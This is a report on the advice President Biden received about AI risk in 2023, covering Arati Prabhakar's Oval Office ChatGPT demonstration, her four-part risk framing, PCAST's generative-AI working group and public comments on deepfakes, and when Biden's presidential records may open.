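# What President Biden's science advisers and expert meetings told him about AI risk in 2023

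## Who advised President Biden on AI in 2023, and how do we know what they said?

During 2023 President Joe Biden took advice on artificial intelligence (AI) from his science adviser, his senior staff, a council of outside scientists, company executives and civil-society advocates. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its popularity drew officials' attention to generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or other content from a prompt. On 30 October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies many tasks on AI and required leading developers to share safety test results with the government. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

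Some of the people who briefed Biden worried about disasters that future AI systems might cause, others about discrimination by systems already in use, and others about convincing fakes. They spoke to him mostly in private, so any account of their influence depends on who had access to him and what kind of record each conversation left.

### The offices around the president

Congress created the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in 1976, after President Nixon had abolished the earlier system of science advice. The office advises the president, helps set research priorities in the federal budget and coordinates the agencies that fund science. It can also publish policy frameworks, such as its nonbinding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights of October 2022. According to *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2023), a Congressional Research Service briefing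 for members of Congress, the director's access to the president depends partly on whether the president also appoints the director as Assistant to the President for Science and Technology. That post needs no Senate confirmation, allows for confidential advice and may bring more status and access. Neither George W. Bush nor Trump in his first term gave an OSTP director this title. Biden did, and he was also the first president to put a science adviser in the Cabinet.

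Arati Prabhakar, an applied physicist who had run the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, became director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in October 2022, after the Senate confirmed her on 22 September. She was also Biden's science adviser and a member of his Cabinet.

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) brings in people from outside the federal government. President George H. W. Bush founded it by executive order in 1990, and every president since has re-established it. At the start of 2023 it had 27 unpaid members and three co-chairs: Prabhakar, Frances Arnold and Maria Zuber. The Department of Energy funds the council and spent $366,000 on it in fiscal year 2022. The council answers requests from the president or the science adviser, so its members see the president when the White House arranges a meeting, and Prabhakar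 was their regular link to him. Biden's order setting up the council asked for advice on national security and racial equity, among other subjects. Trump's equivalent order had included national security but not racial equity.

Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff for policy, led the White House's work on AI policy in 2023. He had been President Clinton's domestic policy adviser and Biden's chief of staff when Biden was vice president, and he was close enough to Biden to spend a weekend with him at Camp David. The president appoints the deputy chief of staff for policy without Senate confirmation. No statute creates the post, and its holder runs no agency. The deputy settles disputes between departments, moves proposals toward a decision and helps determine which ones reach the president. The job involves seeing the president routinely, often several times a day, and taking part in conversations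 that no public schedule lists.

The National Security Council (NSC) is the president's forum for defense, intelligence and foreign policy. The president chairs it by law, and its staff work for him under the national security adviser, who normally briefs him in person. Justice Connection's *What Does OLC’s Opinion on the Presidential Records Act Mean* recounts that a federal appeals court held in the 1990s that the council exists solely to advise and assist the president. That ruling determines how long the council's files stay closed. Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown University scholar of cybersecurity and AI, worked at OSTP and on the NSC staff before he became the White House's special adviser on AI. He helped Reed turn the year's advice into the executive order.

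### Three kinds of worry

Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes mass death or comparable damage, for example by helping someone with little training make a biological weapon. It also includes cyberattacks on vital systems and loss of human control over AI. Extinction risk, also called existential risk, is the part of catastrophic risk in which AI ends humanity. Many people who consider AI-assisted weapons a serious danger doubt that AI will end humanity, so evidence that Biden heard about these weapons doesn't show that he heard about extinction risk.

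Civil-rights harms come from automated systems already in use, and include discrimination, wrongful arrest, surveillance and denial of services. The standard example is police facial recognition, which performs unevenly across racial groups. Boak and O'Brien (2023) noted the technology's connection to mistaken arrests in their Associated Press report, *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry*.

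AI-made deception means false text, images, audio or video produced by AI. For example, a scammer can copy a person's voice from a short recording and use it to call an elderly relative and ask for money. Reed told the Associated Press that Biden had heard voice cloning that needed only three seconds of speech. The categories partly overlap, since fake messages that send Black voters to the wrong polling place would be both deception and a civil-rights harm, but they lead to different remedies and have different advocates.

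A president need not choose among the three, but their advocates had to share Biden's time. His last review of the order, on 26 October, was scheduled for 30 minutes and lasted 70, in a week when he was also dealing with a mass shooting in Maine, the Israel-Hamas war and the choice of a new House speaker.

Expert staff were also scarce. OSTP had an estimated 33 full-time positions of its own in fiscal year 2022, but a staff list from that October named 136 people. The difference suggests that the office relied heavily on people on loan from agencies and universities and on fellows with outside funding. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, objected that some of the outside funding reportedly came from Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive with investments in fields that OSTP helps shape.

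The office also divided the subject among its teams. According to the Congressional Research Service, in February 2023 the National Security Team was responsible for reducing catastrophic risks, including those from biological, cyber and autonomous technologies. The Science and Society Team worked on fair access to new technology, and the Chief Technology Officer's team coordinated AI policy. None of the six published team descriptions mentioned deepfakes or disinformation. This is weak evidence that the office neglected them, since staff can work on subjects that a web page omits, but no team was clearly responsible for them in early 2023.

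Legal powers were even harder to divide among the different AI risks. A president can direct federal agencies by executive order but needs a statute to compel a private company. For the safety tests, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct industry for national defense. That law applies much more readily to a model that could help build weapons than to a biased hiring program. Civil-rights statutes already banned discrimination, but agencies must enforce them case by case, and some of the disputed systems belonged to the government itself. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden official who had helped write principles for AI, told Boak and O'Brien that law enforcement's use of AI, including at the border, was one of the biggest challenges inside the federal government. For fake content, the order relied on Commerce Department guidance on labels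 and watermarks.

### The main events of 2023

- **March:** Prabhakar demonstrates ChatGPT to Biden.
- **4 April:** Biden meets PCAST at the White House to discuss AI.
- **4 May:** Vice President Kamala Harris and Biden meet the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.
- **19 May:** PCAST holds a public session on AI.
- **1 June:** Biden mentions scientists' fears about AI in a speech to graduates of the US Air Force Academy.
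- **20 June:** Biden meets eight experts at the Fairmont Hotel in San Francisco.
- **July:** Harris meets civil-rights, labor and consumer groups. On 21 July Biden announces the first voluntary commitments, which are safety promises from leading AI companies.
- **27 September:** Biden meets PCAST again, in San Francisco.
- **30 October:** Biden signs the executive order.

### What the public record contains

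The fullest official text from the closed meetings is usually the president's opening statement. The San Francisco transcript, Biden's *Remarks in a Meeting With Business and Academic Leaders on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is typical. Biden thanked Prabhakar and the governor of California, and listed what his administration had done about privacy, bias, disinformation and the safety of new systems. He said he had "a lot to learn" and asked the press to leave. The transcript ends with reporters' questions about his son's plea deal and includes nothing the experts said. Ambrose (2023), in *PCAST Briefs Biden on AI Risks and Opportunities*, reported the same pattern at the April meeting, with brief public remarks followed by a private discussion.

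Such remarks are good evidence of what the White House wanted to stress that day, but not of what the guests told the president, because he spoke before they did. An editorial note beneath the San Francisco transcript identifies the executives whom Biden said he had met in May as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. A hasty reader could assume that they also attended the June meeting. The transcript's title describes the June guests as business and academic leaders, while Boak and O'Brien called them civil society advocates.

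After some closed meetings, the White House also publishes a short official summary called a readout. It normally names those present and describes the topics in a sentence or two. Officials choose what to include, and they seldom record disagreement or attribute an argument to a particular guest. If a readout mentions a subject, somebody probably raised it, but the absence of a subject is only weak evidence that nobody did.

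Interviews with aides add detail but call for more caution. Reed's description of a president who was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" appeared on the morning of the signing, when the White House had strong reason to present Biden as engaged and well informed. The same caution applies to chief of staff Jeff Zients, who recalled Biden telling his staff that they could not "move at a normal government pace". Both men were in a position to know, and their examples are specific enough to be useful. But Reed described what Biden saw and heard, without saying what he himself had advised. Outside participants have a different bias, because they mainly remember and repeat their own contributions. A guest who talks to journalists can therefore appear more prominent in the record than one who doesn't.

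PCAST is a partial exception because the law on federal advisory committees generally requires such bodies to meet in public and keep minutes. Its session of 19 May therefore left a much fuller record than its private conversations with Biden. OSTP's files are also easier to obtain than the president's, at least in principle, because the office counts as an agency under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request government documents. However, OSTP can withhold internal deliberations.

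Some exchanges may have left no record. In March 2022, House Republicans accused OSTP of using Signal, an encrypted messaging app, in a way that could evade records laws. Their complaint concerned the office under Prabhakar's predecessor, Eric Lander, so it does not show how the office communicated in 2023.

### When Biden's papers open

The memos, briefing notes and emails that could settle many of these questions fall under the Presidential Records Act of 1978, which made the official papers of the president, his immediate staff and the NSC public property. The National Archives took custody of Biden's records on 20 January 2025. The public can file FOIA requests for them from 20 January 2030, five years after he left office, according to the Biden Presidential Library's *Frequently Asked Questions*, though the library may open some sooner. The same five-year rule applied to records of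 Trump's first term, for which the Trump Presidential Library's *Submit a FOIA Request* gives an opening date of 20 January 2026.

Records of advice could take much longer to become public. Before leaving office, a president may close certain categories of record for up to twelve years, including confidential communications that request or submit advice. If Biden used that option, memos to him from Prabhakar, Reed or Buchanan could stay closed until January 2037. Even then, release is not automatic. *American Historical Association v. Trump* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, sets out the steps. The Archivist notifies the former president and the sitting one, then waits 60 days, and either president can extend the wait by 30 days. The former president may claim privilege. If the sitting president upholds the claim, the papers stay closed; if he rejects it,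 the former president can still sue. Congressional committees and courts can obtain records earlier by subpoena, and a sitting president can obtain them earlier if he needs them for official business.

The process is also slow. In January 2026 the National Archives (2026) notified the White House that it intended to release 96 emails from Biden's vice presidency, which had ended nine years earlier.

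On 1 April 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the whole Act is unconstitutional and that the president need not comply with it. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* (2026) that such opinions customarily bind the executive branch but not the courts. On 20 May Judge John Bates found the Act likely constitutional and ordered White House staff to keep following it. The government appealed. The appeals judges questioned its lawyer sharply at a hearing on 16 October, according to Hallas (2026) in *Appeals court questions Trump push to own presidential records*. They had not announced a decision by early November.

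Bates's order binds the current White House, but Biden's papers are at the National Archives, so the order does less for them than it might seem. Bates thought the plaintiffs might lack standing to sue the Archives because they had not yet shown that it had harmed them. One plaintiff, the watchdog group American Oversight (2026), warned that the Justice Department's opinion could also disrupt the release of earlier presidents' records. The group has a stake in the case, but its concern is reasonable. Before the 1970s, presidents owned their papers and could keep or destroy them. If the government's argument prevails, Biden might be able to claim his own, which would make the 2030 date largely meaningless.

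## What did Arati Prabhakar show and tell the president?

Biden's papers are still closed, so the best evidence of what Prabhakar told him is her own later description. She gave it to Steven Levy of the technology magazine Wired in a May 2024 interview, which the newsletter Ben's Bites reposted. According to Levy, she had been teaching senior officials about AI for some time when she carried a laptop into the Oval Office in March 2023.

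### The Oval Office demonstration

Prabhakar and her colleagues picked a subject that Biden would enjoy. He had just given Bruce Springsteen the National Medal of Arts, and at the ceremony he had joked about Springsteen's home state of New Jersey and mentioned its lawsuit with Delaware, Biden's own state. Prabhakar had never heard of the case. The group first asked ChatGPT to explain it to a first grader, and the reply began "OK, kiddo" and described having a fight with someone. They then asked for a Supreme Court brief, and ChatGPT produced a formal legal analysis. It also wrote a song about the case in Springsteen's style. The song was only text, Prabhakar said in The Verge's *Biden’s top tech adviser says AI is a ‘today problem’* (2024). The group also generated images, including one of Biden's dog Commander sitting behind the Resolute desk. She did not say which program made them.

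Prabhakar recalled Biden saying, "Wow, I can't believe it could do that." He already knew about AI, but now that he had tried it himself, she had an opening to explain it. She told Wired that a chatbot, though it may seem magical, is a computer system that people train on data and then use to make "startlingly good statistical predictions".

She explained this more fully in a speech on 14 November 2023, published with Cuéllar and Prabhakar (2023), in *The Future of AI Governance*. The model behind a chatbot calculates which fragments of words are most likely to answer the prompt and strings them together, although the chatbot can look like an improved search engine that stitches together pieces of information. Good training data therefore helps but doesn't guarantee a good answer. She may not have gone into this much detail with Biden.

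Some kinds of AI are much easier to demonstrate on a laptop than others. At a public event in July 2024, transcribed in Brookings' *The State of US AI Innovation and Readiness* (2024), Prabhakar said that AI was already involved in airline prices, medical diagnoses and mortgage decisions, but mostly out of sight. Chatbots and image generators made it visible to everyone. It would be hard to show a president a biased mortgage model in a few minutes, but the picture of Commander was itself a harmless fake. Of the three main worries about AI, deception was the one Biden could see most directly that day. Nothing in Prabhakar's account suggests that she chose the examples for this reason, and she described no demonstration involving weapons or discrimination.

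### What changed in Biden

Levy asked which issues engaged Biden most after the demonstration. Prabhakar did not choose one, but said the main change was in "his sense of urgency" and that he told his staff to manage AI's risks so that the country could have its benefits.

She added in TIME's *Arati Prabhakar* (September 2024) that Biden turned at once to how people would use the technology, what other countries were doing and what the risks were. The Wired version leaves out the question about other countries, but the two accounts don't conflict.

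Both accounts came more than a year after the event, from an official who had helped produce the executive order and was still defending it in an election year. Quartz also changed a detail when it summarized the Wired interview. It reported that Biden himself asked ChatGPT the first question, but Prabhakar had said only that "we" did.

Some evidence from 2023 supports Prabhakar's account. Around the time of the May White House meeting with company executives, officials said Biden had used ChatGPT, according to The AI Daily Brief's *President Biden Has Used ChatGPT*. In an August interview with the Associated Press, published by Fortune as *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks will be*, she said she had talked with him about AI "several times". She said he wanted to understand what AI was and how people used it, and then went straight to the consequences. Asked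 when the government would act, she answered "fast", and said this came "directly from the top". So she was describing an impatient president well before the order existed, although she is still the only witness. She also had other opportunities to brief him, as co-chair of PCAST and as the adviser seated beside him in San Francisco in June.

Biden's administration had already dealt with AI before the demonstration. In February 2023, he signed an order on racial equity that, among other things, directed agencies to address discrimination by algorithms. TIME suggested that the October order might not have happened without Prabhakar. That is possible, but ChatGPT's popularity and Biden's other advisers also created pressure for an order, and their effects are hard to separate from hers.

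### Four kinds of risk

Prabhakar told Levy that the White House had deliberately covered a broad set of risks, which she sorted into four groups. She had used the same groups, in the same sequence, in *Testimony of Arati Prabhakar* (2023), given to a House subcommittee on 14 September, more than six weeks before Biden signed the executive order.

She began with information integrity and fraud. Generative AI had made it easier to produce realistic fakes, which criminals could use to cheat older people or manipulate financial markets. Fakes could also lead people to doubt genuine video, such as video used as evidence in court.

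She told the subcommittee that many of AI's current safety and security dangers came from its limitations and misuse, as when an automated vehicle crashes or a military system makes an error on the battlefield. She said more advanced systems could reduce the knowledge and skill needed to disable critical infrastructure or develop a new biological threat.

Prabhakar's examples of harm to civil rights had already happened. AI had contributed to less accurate medical diagnoses for Black people and higher mortgage rates for Hispanic people. She also put privacy in this group, along with censorship by authoritarian governments. The last group, jobs and the economy, included job losses, the use of creators' work to train models, and the power of companies that control computing and data.

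Prabhakar did not mention extinction or loss of human control in either list. The disasters in her testimony involve a malicious person using AI or a system that works badly. She left out a different danger, a capable system that pursues goals its operators don't share, though it could have fitted under safety and security. Testimony to Congress presents an administration's agreed position, so she may have told Biden more in private.

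The order in which Prabhakar listed AI risks changed with the occasion, so it is not a reliable ranking of them. On 30 March 2023, in the same month as the demonstration, she spoke to foreign ministers and other guests at the Summit for Democracy. *Remarks of OSTP Director Arati Prabhakar at the Summit for Democracy* (2023) shows that she started with Black men whom police had wrongly arrested after relying on facial recognition, and with a hiring system that marked down résumés referring to women. She then turned to "reality distortion" and the safety of physical, cyber and biological systems, and warned that all these risks would grow. When the Associated Press asked in August which applications concerned her, she first mentioned people coaxing a chatbot into explaining how to build a weapon. She went on to bias, wrongful arrests and privacy, but did not mention deepfakes.

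Prabhakar mentioned civil-rights harms and some form of attack or weapon on all three occasions. She listed deception first in September but did not mention it in August. If her private advice resembled her public statements, Biden heard regularly about discrimination and AI-assisted attacks, and slightly less often about deception.

In her November speech, two weeks after the signing, Prabhakar also used the word "catastrophic" broadly, applying it to three kinds of harm. A cyberattack or biological attack could cause a disaster within weeks or months, she said. Distorted information could take years to destroy people's trust in one another and in the idea of truth. Bias could cause harm over decades, as parents missed out on jobs and mortgages and their children grew up with fewer chances.

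This argument has some merit, since slow harms to millions of people can add up to more than a single disaster. But her scheme sorts catastrophes by how quickly they happen and leaves out an important difference, which is whether they can be reversed. A society can change its lending rules and compensate people, but it can't undo mass death. People who worry most about extinction usually do so because it would be permanent.

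### Her answer on extinction

Levy wrote in his introduction to the Wired interview that some people feared human extinction, but Prabhakar did not mention it in the interview. Her most direct public answer came in June 2024, when The Verge asked whether she accepted that AI companies were on a path to ending humanity if nobody stopped them.

Prabhakar found it ironic that people who warned about the end of the world concluded that they should be the ones in charge. She called the discussion of AI safety "garbled" because some people meant biased algorithms, others misinformation and others new weapons. She said devastating harms were already happening, such as deepfake nude images of women and girls, which she called "a today problem". She said the people in her office were "not philosophers" and had to make policy.

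Prabhakar never said whether she thought extinction was likely. She answered by discussing what officials should work on first, and someone who took the risk seriously could have said much of the same. She also said the government should prepare now to avoid later problems. But her tone was skeptical, and she did not say the danger was real when she had a clear chance to.

The example of deepfake nudes is also uncertain evidence about 2023, because Prabhakar may not have stressed them to Biden before 2024. In an interview the same month, *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director Arati Prabhakar* (Hendrix, 2024), she recalled that a year earlier people had been wondering which harm from generative AI would first appear on a massive scale. By 2024 she thought it was these images.

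Her skepticism rested on a practical argument about what governments can control. She told The Verge that a model is a collection of numbers called weights, and that restricting it is "not like controlling nuclear materials". Biological design tools that could help an attacker would also help researchers find cancer treatments. She therefore preferred to start with harmful uses, many of which were already illegal. In her November 2023 speech she had given figures that suggested control would be difficult. The company MosaicML had spent $450,000 to match the performance of OpenAI's GPT-3, which had cost more than $4 million to train, and people could adapt existing models to special purposes for as little as $100. Users had broken many of the companies' safeguards within days or weeks of release.

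Regulating how people use AI works reasonably well against fraud or biased lending, because investigators can find a person or company to hold responsible. It protects less against a biological attack, because punishment would come too late, and very little if the model itself were the source of the danger. Prabhakar came close to describing that last problem when she told The Verge that risk increases as people build AI into systems that act in the world, such as a car or a missile, but she didn't connect this to the question about humanity's survival.

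Since leaving office in January 2025, Prabhakar has mostly defended public funding for research (Michel 2025, *Arati Prabhakar*). At a Harvard forum that October, she said that people would use AI for good and for ill and that the government must manage the harms. The excerpts from the event in Hughes (2025), *Former White House science advisor warns of lasting damage from Trump-era research cuts*, contain nothing about extinction. A little later, as the Trump administration tried to stop states from regulating AI, she criticized the federal government for failing to manage AI's harms to children, according to Briefly's *'Huge red flag'*.

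### How her career bears on her emphasis

In 1984, Prabhakar became the first woman to earn a doctorate in applied physics at the California Institute of Technology, with a thesis on semiconductor materials. *Her job* (Harvey, 2024) describes how she then alternated between government and business. After a fellowship at the congressional Office of Technology Assessment, she ran semiconductor research at DARPA. In 1993, at 34, she became head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards. She left in 1997 and spent 15 years in Silicon Valley, including a decade as a partner in a venture capital firm, before returning to DARPA in 2012 to lead it under President Obama.

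Prabhakar drew her main examples of future attacks from cybersecurity and biology, two fields where she had seen what AI could do as director of DARPA. She told the audience at Brookings that the agency was already using machine learning during her tenure to find patterns in cyber intrusions and to sort through an Ebola survivor's antibodies for possible treatments. The technology was still poor at handling speech and text. She also created DARPA's Biological Technologies Office.

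Prabhakar's interest in testing resembles NIST's work. She often compared AI to medicine before clinical trials, when anyone could sell a powder that might cure or kill. She told the Associated Press that trials don't reveal exactly how a drug will act on each cell, but they show whether it is safe enough to use. Similarly, people could rely on an AI system that nobody fully understands if the tests were good enough, though she acknowledged that they were not yet. In the same interview, Prabhakar, a former executive and investor, said voluntary promises would not be sufficient because even well-intentioned companies could go only as far as their markets allowed.

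The office Prabhakar took over may partly explain her repeated attention to wrongful arrests and biased hiring. OSTP published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in the month she arrived, after Alondra Nelson had led the office in an acting capacity for several months. Staff must have done most of the work before Prabhakar came, and she then cited the document in her speeches as a statement of the administration's values.

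## What did the president's science council work on?

Prabhakar also advised Biden as a co-chair of PCAST, alongside Frances Arnold, a chemical engineer at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), and Maria Zuber, a geophysicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In 2023, the council studied AI, patient safety, nutrition, the social sciences, and how physical infrastructure can keep working when its digital controls fail. In its work on AI, the council first asked the public about deception and later wrote a report about scientific research.

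### Public sessions and private ones

To prepare formal advice, PCAST, a federal advisory committee, has a small working group of members study a subject, consult experts and draft a report. The full council then discusses the draft in a public session and votes on it. The council streams these sessions online and publishes minutes, which its co-chairs certify. It must also treat written comments from the public as public documents, as it explained when it released a batch of them (PCAST, 2023). People can also ask to speak at a meeting, but nobody did so in time for the May 2023 meeting, according to its minutes (PCAST, *Public Meeting of the President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, 2023).

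Members also meet in closed preparatory sessions, where they hear updates from the working groups and plan their next steps. The minutes cover these sessions, and the council's private discussions with the president, in a few lines at most.

### The meeting of 4 April

At the council's April meeting, Biden said that AI could help with disease and climate change but might also endanger society, the economy and national security (Biden, 2023, *Remarks in a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers*). He cited the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and named privacy, bias and disinformation as problems to address. He added that technology companies had a responsibility to make sure their products were safe before releasing them.

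Biden spoke longer about social media than about any danger specific to AI. He said social media had already shown the harm that powerful technology can do without safeguards, especially to young people's mental health. He asked Congress to limit the personal data that companies collect and to ban advertising targeted at children.

As the public part of the meeting ended, before the private discussion began, a reporter asked Biden whether AI was dangerous. "It remains to be seen," he answered. "It could be." Members discussed the meeting in a closed session in May, but the minutes don't record what they or Biden had said at it.

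### A working group that began with deception

On 13 May PCAST announced a working group on generative AI. Its leaders were Laura Greene, a physicist at Florida State University and chief scientist of the National High Magnetic Field Laboratory, and Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles. Three other members came from universities: the physicist Saul Perlmutter, the computer scientist William Press, and Jon Levin, the dean of Stanford's business school.

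The remaining four worked for technology companies. Bill Dally was chief scientist of Nvidia and Lisa Su was chief executive of AMD, both of which sell chips for AI. Eric Horvitz was Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Phil Venables headed information security at Google Cloud. All four understood the technology well, but their employers stood to gain or lose from any rules the group might propose. Microsoft and Google also had another way to reach the president, since their chief executives had met him nine days earlier.

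None of the working group's nine members held a post devoted to civil rights or propaganda. The full council included Lisa Cooper, who directed a center for health equity at Johns Hopkins University, and Jennifer Richeson, a Yale psychologist who studies relations between racial groups, but neither joined the working group.

In its announcement, PCAST warned that people could use generative AI to spread disinformation and impersonate others. It also mentioned polarization, bias, privacy, intellectual property and the danger to democracy if citizens could no longer understand events. It left out weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The council invited comments of up to five pages by 1 August and especially welcomed answers to five questions, in summary:

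1. When convincing fakes are easy to make, how can people find trustworthy information and confirm where a piece of media came from?
2. How should society deal with malicious people who use AI to manipulate what citizens believe?
3. Which technologies, policies and infrastructure could detect and counter AI-generated disinformation?
4. How can the public still reach elected representatives if AI-generated noise fills their inboxes?
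5. How can everyone, including leaders in science, politics, industry and education, learn to recognize AI-generated misinformation and impersonation?

All five questions concern deception, which is strong evidence that one group of Biden's advisers chose to examine it before discrimination or catastrophe. But Tao described disinformation as the group's initial focus, and PCAST said it might ask for more comments on generative AI later. PCAST also directed people to three other federal requests for comment, on national AI priorities, employers' use of automated tools to monitor workers, and accountability for AI systems. Officials were therefore already collecting views on some civil-rights harms elsewhere.

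### Six talks on 19 May

Six days after the announcement, the council met in San Diego and heard three talks on AI in science and three on AI's effects on society. Prabhakar was at a Group of Seven (G7) meeting in Japan and missed the talks. Dally, Horvitz, Su and Venables attended.

Anima Anandkumar, of Caltech and Nvidia, described a language model her team had trained on the genomes of known viruses and bacteria. When the team added coronavirus variants from the first year of the pandemic, the model predicted later ones, including delta and omicron. It also generated variants that had not yet appeared, which could help scientists prepare vaccines and drugs. In other projects, her team had made weather forecasts about 45,000 times faster than existing models and designed a catheter that reduced bacterial contamination about a hundredfold. The summary of her talk covers only the benefits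 and does not discuss whether a model that can propose new forms of a virus could be misused.

Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, spoke about AlphaFold, which predicts the shape of a protein in seconds. Finding the shape in a laboratory can take years. AlphaFold had predicted the shapes of all 200 million known proteins, and biologists were using the results to work on a better malaria vaccine and on enzymes that break down plastic. Hassabis urged scientists to be bold and responsible, and said that ethics and safety had been central to DeepMind's work from the beginning. The summary of his talk contains nothing about the risk of extinction from AI, although he signed a public statement on that risk 11 days later.

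Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who would also meet Biden in June, warned that AI was already amplifying human biases. She was enthusiastic about its uses in surgery and elder care. She also cited research from her institute in which AI raised the productivity of contact-center workers by 14 percent on average, with the largest gains among the least skilled. She was concerned that industry increasingly dominated AI research and hiring, and wanted a national research effort to bring universities and government back into the field.

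The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, of the University of Chicago, opened the panel on society. He said ChatGPT had cited articles that never existed and had invented a sexual-harassment scandal about a law professor. Nobody had intended to deceive anyone in these cases, so a policy aimed at malicious users would not have prevented them. Mullainathan asked for research on how to evaluate generative models, because the standard measures for earlier kinds of AI don't apply to them. He also thought AI could make life fairer in some ways. For example, job applicants from disadvantaged backgrounds who had never seen a good cover letter could ask ChatGPT for one.

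Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, was more pessimistic. He argued that since about 1980, companies had automated many tasks without creating new ones for the workers who lost them, and that the real earnings of less educated groups had fallen. He said AI could continue this trend. He also mentioned misinformation, surveillance and bias, and said errors could multiply as language models' mistakes end up online and developers train new models on that text, which then repeat them. He contrasted the goal of building machines smarter than most people with that of building machines that make people better at their work. His objection to the first goal was mainly economic, and the minutes record no fear that such machines would escape human control. He thought it would take "a significant regulatory shock" to change the industry's direction.

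Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, came closest to addressing the working group's questions. In her experiments, most people could not tell AI-written text from human writing. Her team had also trained an earlier version of ChatGPT on students' advocacy letters, used it to write new letters about guns, health and schools, and sent them to members of Congress and 7,200 state legislators. Few replied. She recalled that when the Federal Communications Commission asked for views on net neutrality, only 6 percent of the comments it received were unique. Politicians could mistake a flood of such messages for public opinion, and citizens could stop believing anything they read. She suggested phoning officials instead of emailing them as a partial remedy, but acknowledged that AI can also clone voices. Kreps had worked with OpenAI on national security, and she thought its safeguards were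 inadequate but about as good as it could manage.

According to these summaries, false or manipulative content came up in three of the six talks and bias in two. Weapons, loss of control and extinction came up in none. But the minutes leave out both question periods, and the two panels together lasted just over three hours. The council livestreamed the meeting, so a recording could show whether anyone raised these dangers during the questions.

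### What outsiders asked the group to consider

Most of the comments answered the council's questions, so their focus on deception is weak evidence of what worried the public most. They are more useful as a record of disagreements over what to do about fakes.

One disagreement was over software that detects AI-generated content. Rohit Anabheri Venkata, a small-business owner, wanted better software, but Mack Blackburn and two colleagues at Leidos, a government contractor, warned against depending on it. They cited scores of 0.79 to 0.99 for the best methods of detecting AI-written text, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores were lowest for newer and larger models, and the Leidos team saw no guarantee that detection would remain possible as models improved. In one test, detectors had also wrongly flagged up to 20 percent of students as using AI. The Leidos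 team preferred to record where an image or post came from and show that information to users.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2023) opposed making such records, known as provenance, mandatory. It argued that a mandate would suppress lawful images by people who lack the right tools, do not want to use them, or would be in danger if someone traced the images to them. A voluntary system avoids this harm, but forgers can leave the record out. CDT suggested that the group recommend more transparency and accountability instead.

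Francesca Tripodi of the University of North Carolina and Justin Reich of MIT described how propagandists publish many false pages about an obscure phrase and then encourage people to look it up. Because few reliable pages use the phrase, searchers find the propaganda and feel that they have discovered it on their own. Tripodi and Reich proposed finding these phrases early, so that journalists and others could publish accurate information about them, and teaching people to search more skillfully. They had shown a 90-second instructional video to 822 people, whose scores on a test of search skills improved afterward. They did not report how long the improvement lasted.

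The council heard related evidence at its next public session on 8 September, according to PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2023). Joshua Tucker, a political scientist at New York University, said his research had found that searching online for more information made people more likely to believe false news. This suggests that telling people to check news themselves could backfire unless they also learn how.

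Other comments covered more than fakes. Vince Minerva, writing as a member of the public, proposed federal standards for trustworthy AI, modeled on the cybersecurity rules that the Defense Department writes into its contracts. His 17 categories included safety, privacy, fairness and accountability. He defined accountability by quoting Microsoft on the need to keep AI under human control.

Advocacy groups also sent comments. Public Citizen considered election deepfakes the most acute concern, especially a fake video released too close to a vote for anyone to correct it. Accountable Tech (2023), which campaigns for changes to the online information system, addressed the questions about trustworthy information, manipulation and contact with elected officials. ADL and the Leadership Conference, a civil-rights coalition of more than 240 organizations, also wrote to Greene and Tao, although the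 working group's questions did not mention discrimination. In *President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) and Generative AI*, the Center for AI and Digital Policy criticized the way the council was seeking comments and asked the working group to review the center's complaint about OpenAI to the Federal Trade Commission.

### What Biden discussed with the council on 27 September

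Biden was less hesitant about the danger when he met the council again, at the Fairmont Hotel in San Francisco. In remarks published by the White House, he said AI presented a "profound risk if we don't do it well" and added, "we can't kid ourselves". He promised executive action that fall and praised the 15 companies that had made voluntary commitments, which he said included independent safety testing and watermarks on AI-generated images.

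In September, Biden said he had already met 10 or 12 of the leading figures in AI and had noticed "vast differences" among them over its potential and its dangers. He did not say which dangers they disagreed about. He also mentioned a conversation with Prabhakar that morning, but the topics he recalled were public trust in health advice and rural medical care.

The private discussion was much more optimistic about AI than Biden's opening remarks. According to the minutes, members first talked with him about their report on patient safety and then about how AI could help scientists predict extreme weather, design new materials and understand the origins of the universe. The summary of the discussion doesn't mention any risk from AI. Prabhakar gave a similar account the following April, saying in PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2024)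 that the council had met Biden in 2023 to discuss how AI was transforming research. Her account isn't independent, because she was one of the three co-chairs who certified the September minutes. But the council had little reason to hide a discussion of risk, which would have fitted the message Biden had just given reporters. The most likely explanation is that the council spent most of its time with him describing AI's benefits.

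### How the executive order narrowed the task

The October 2023 executive order asked PCAST to report on AI's potential role in research on "major societal and global challenges." When Tao presented the report on 23 April 2024, he said the order had assigned AI's broader effects, such as those on national security, education and labor markets, to other agencies and groups. The presentation slides, PCAST's *Supercharging Research* (2024), described these effects as "beyond the scope of this report." The order assigned the issue of deception to the Commerce Department.

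The council had already concentrated on science in its September meeting with Biden, so the order did not cause the whole change of direction. Officials were drafting the order then, so the White House may have told members what it would ask for. The members, mostly scientists and engineers, may also have preferred the subject.

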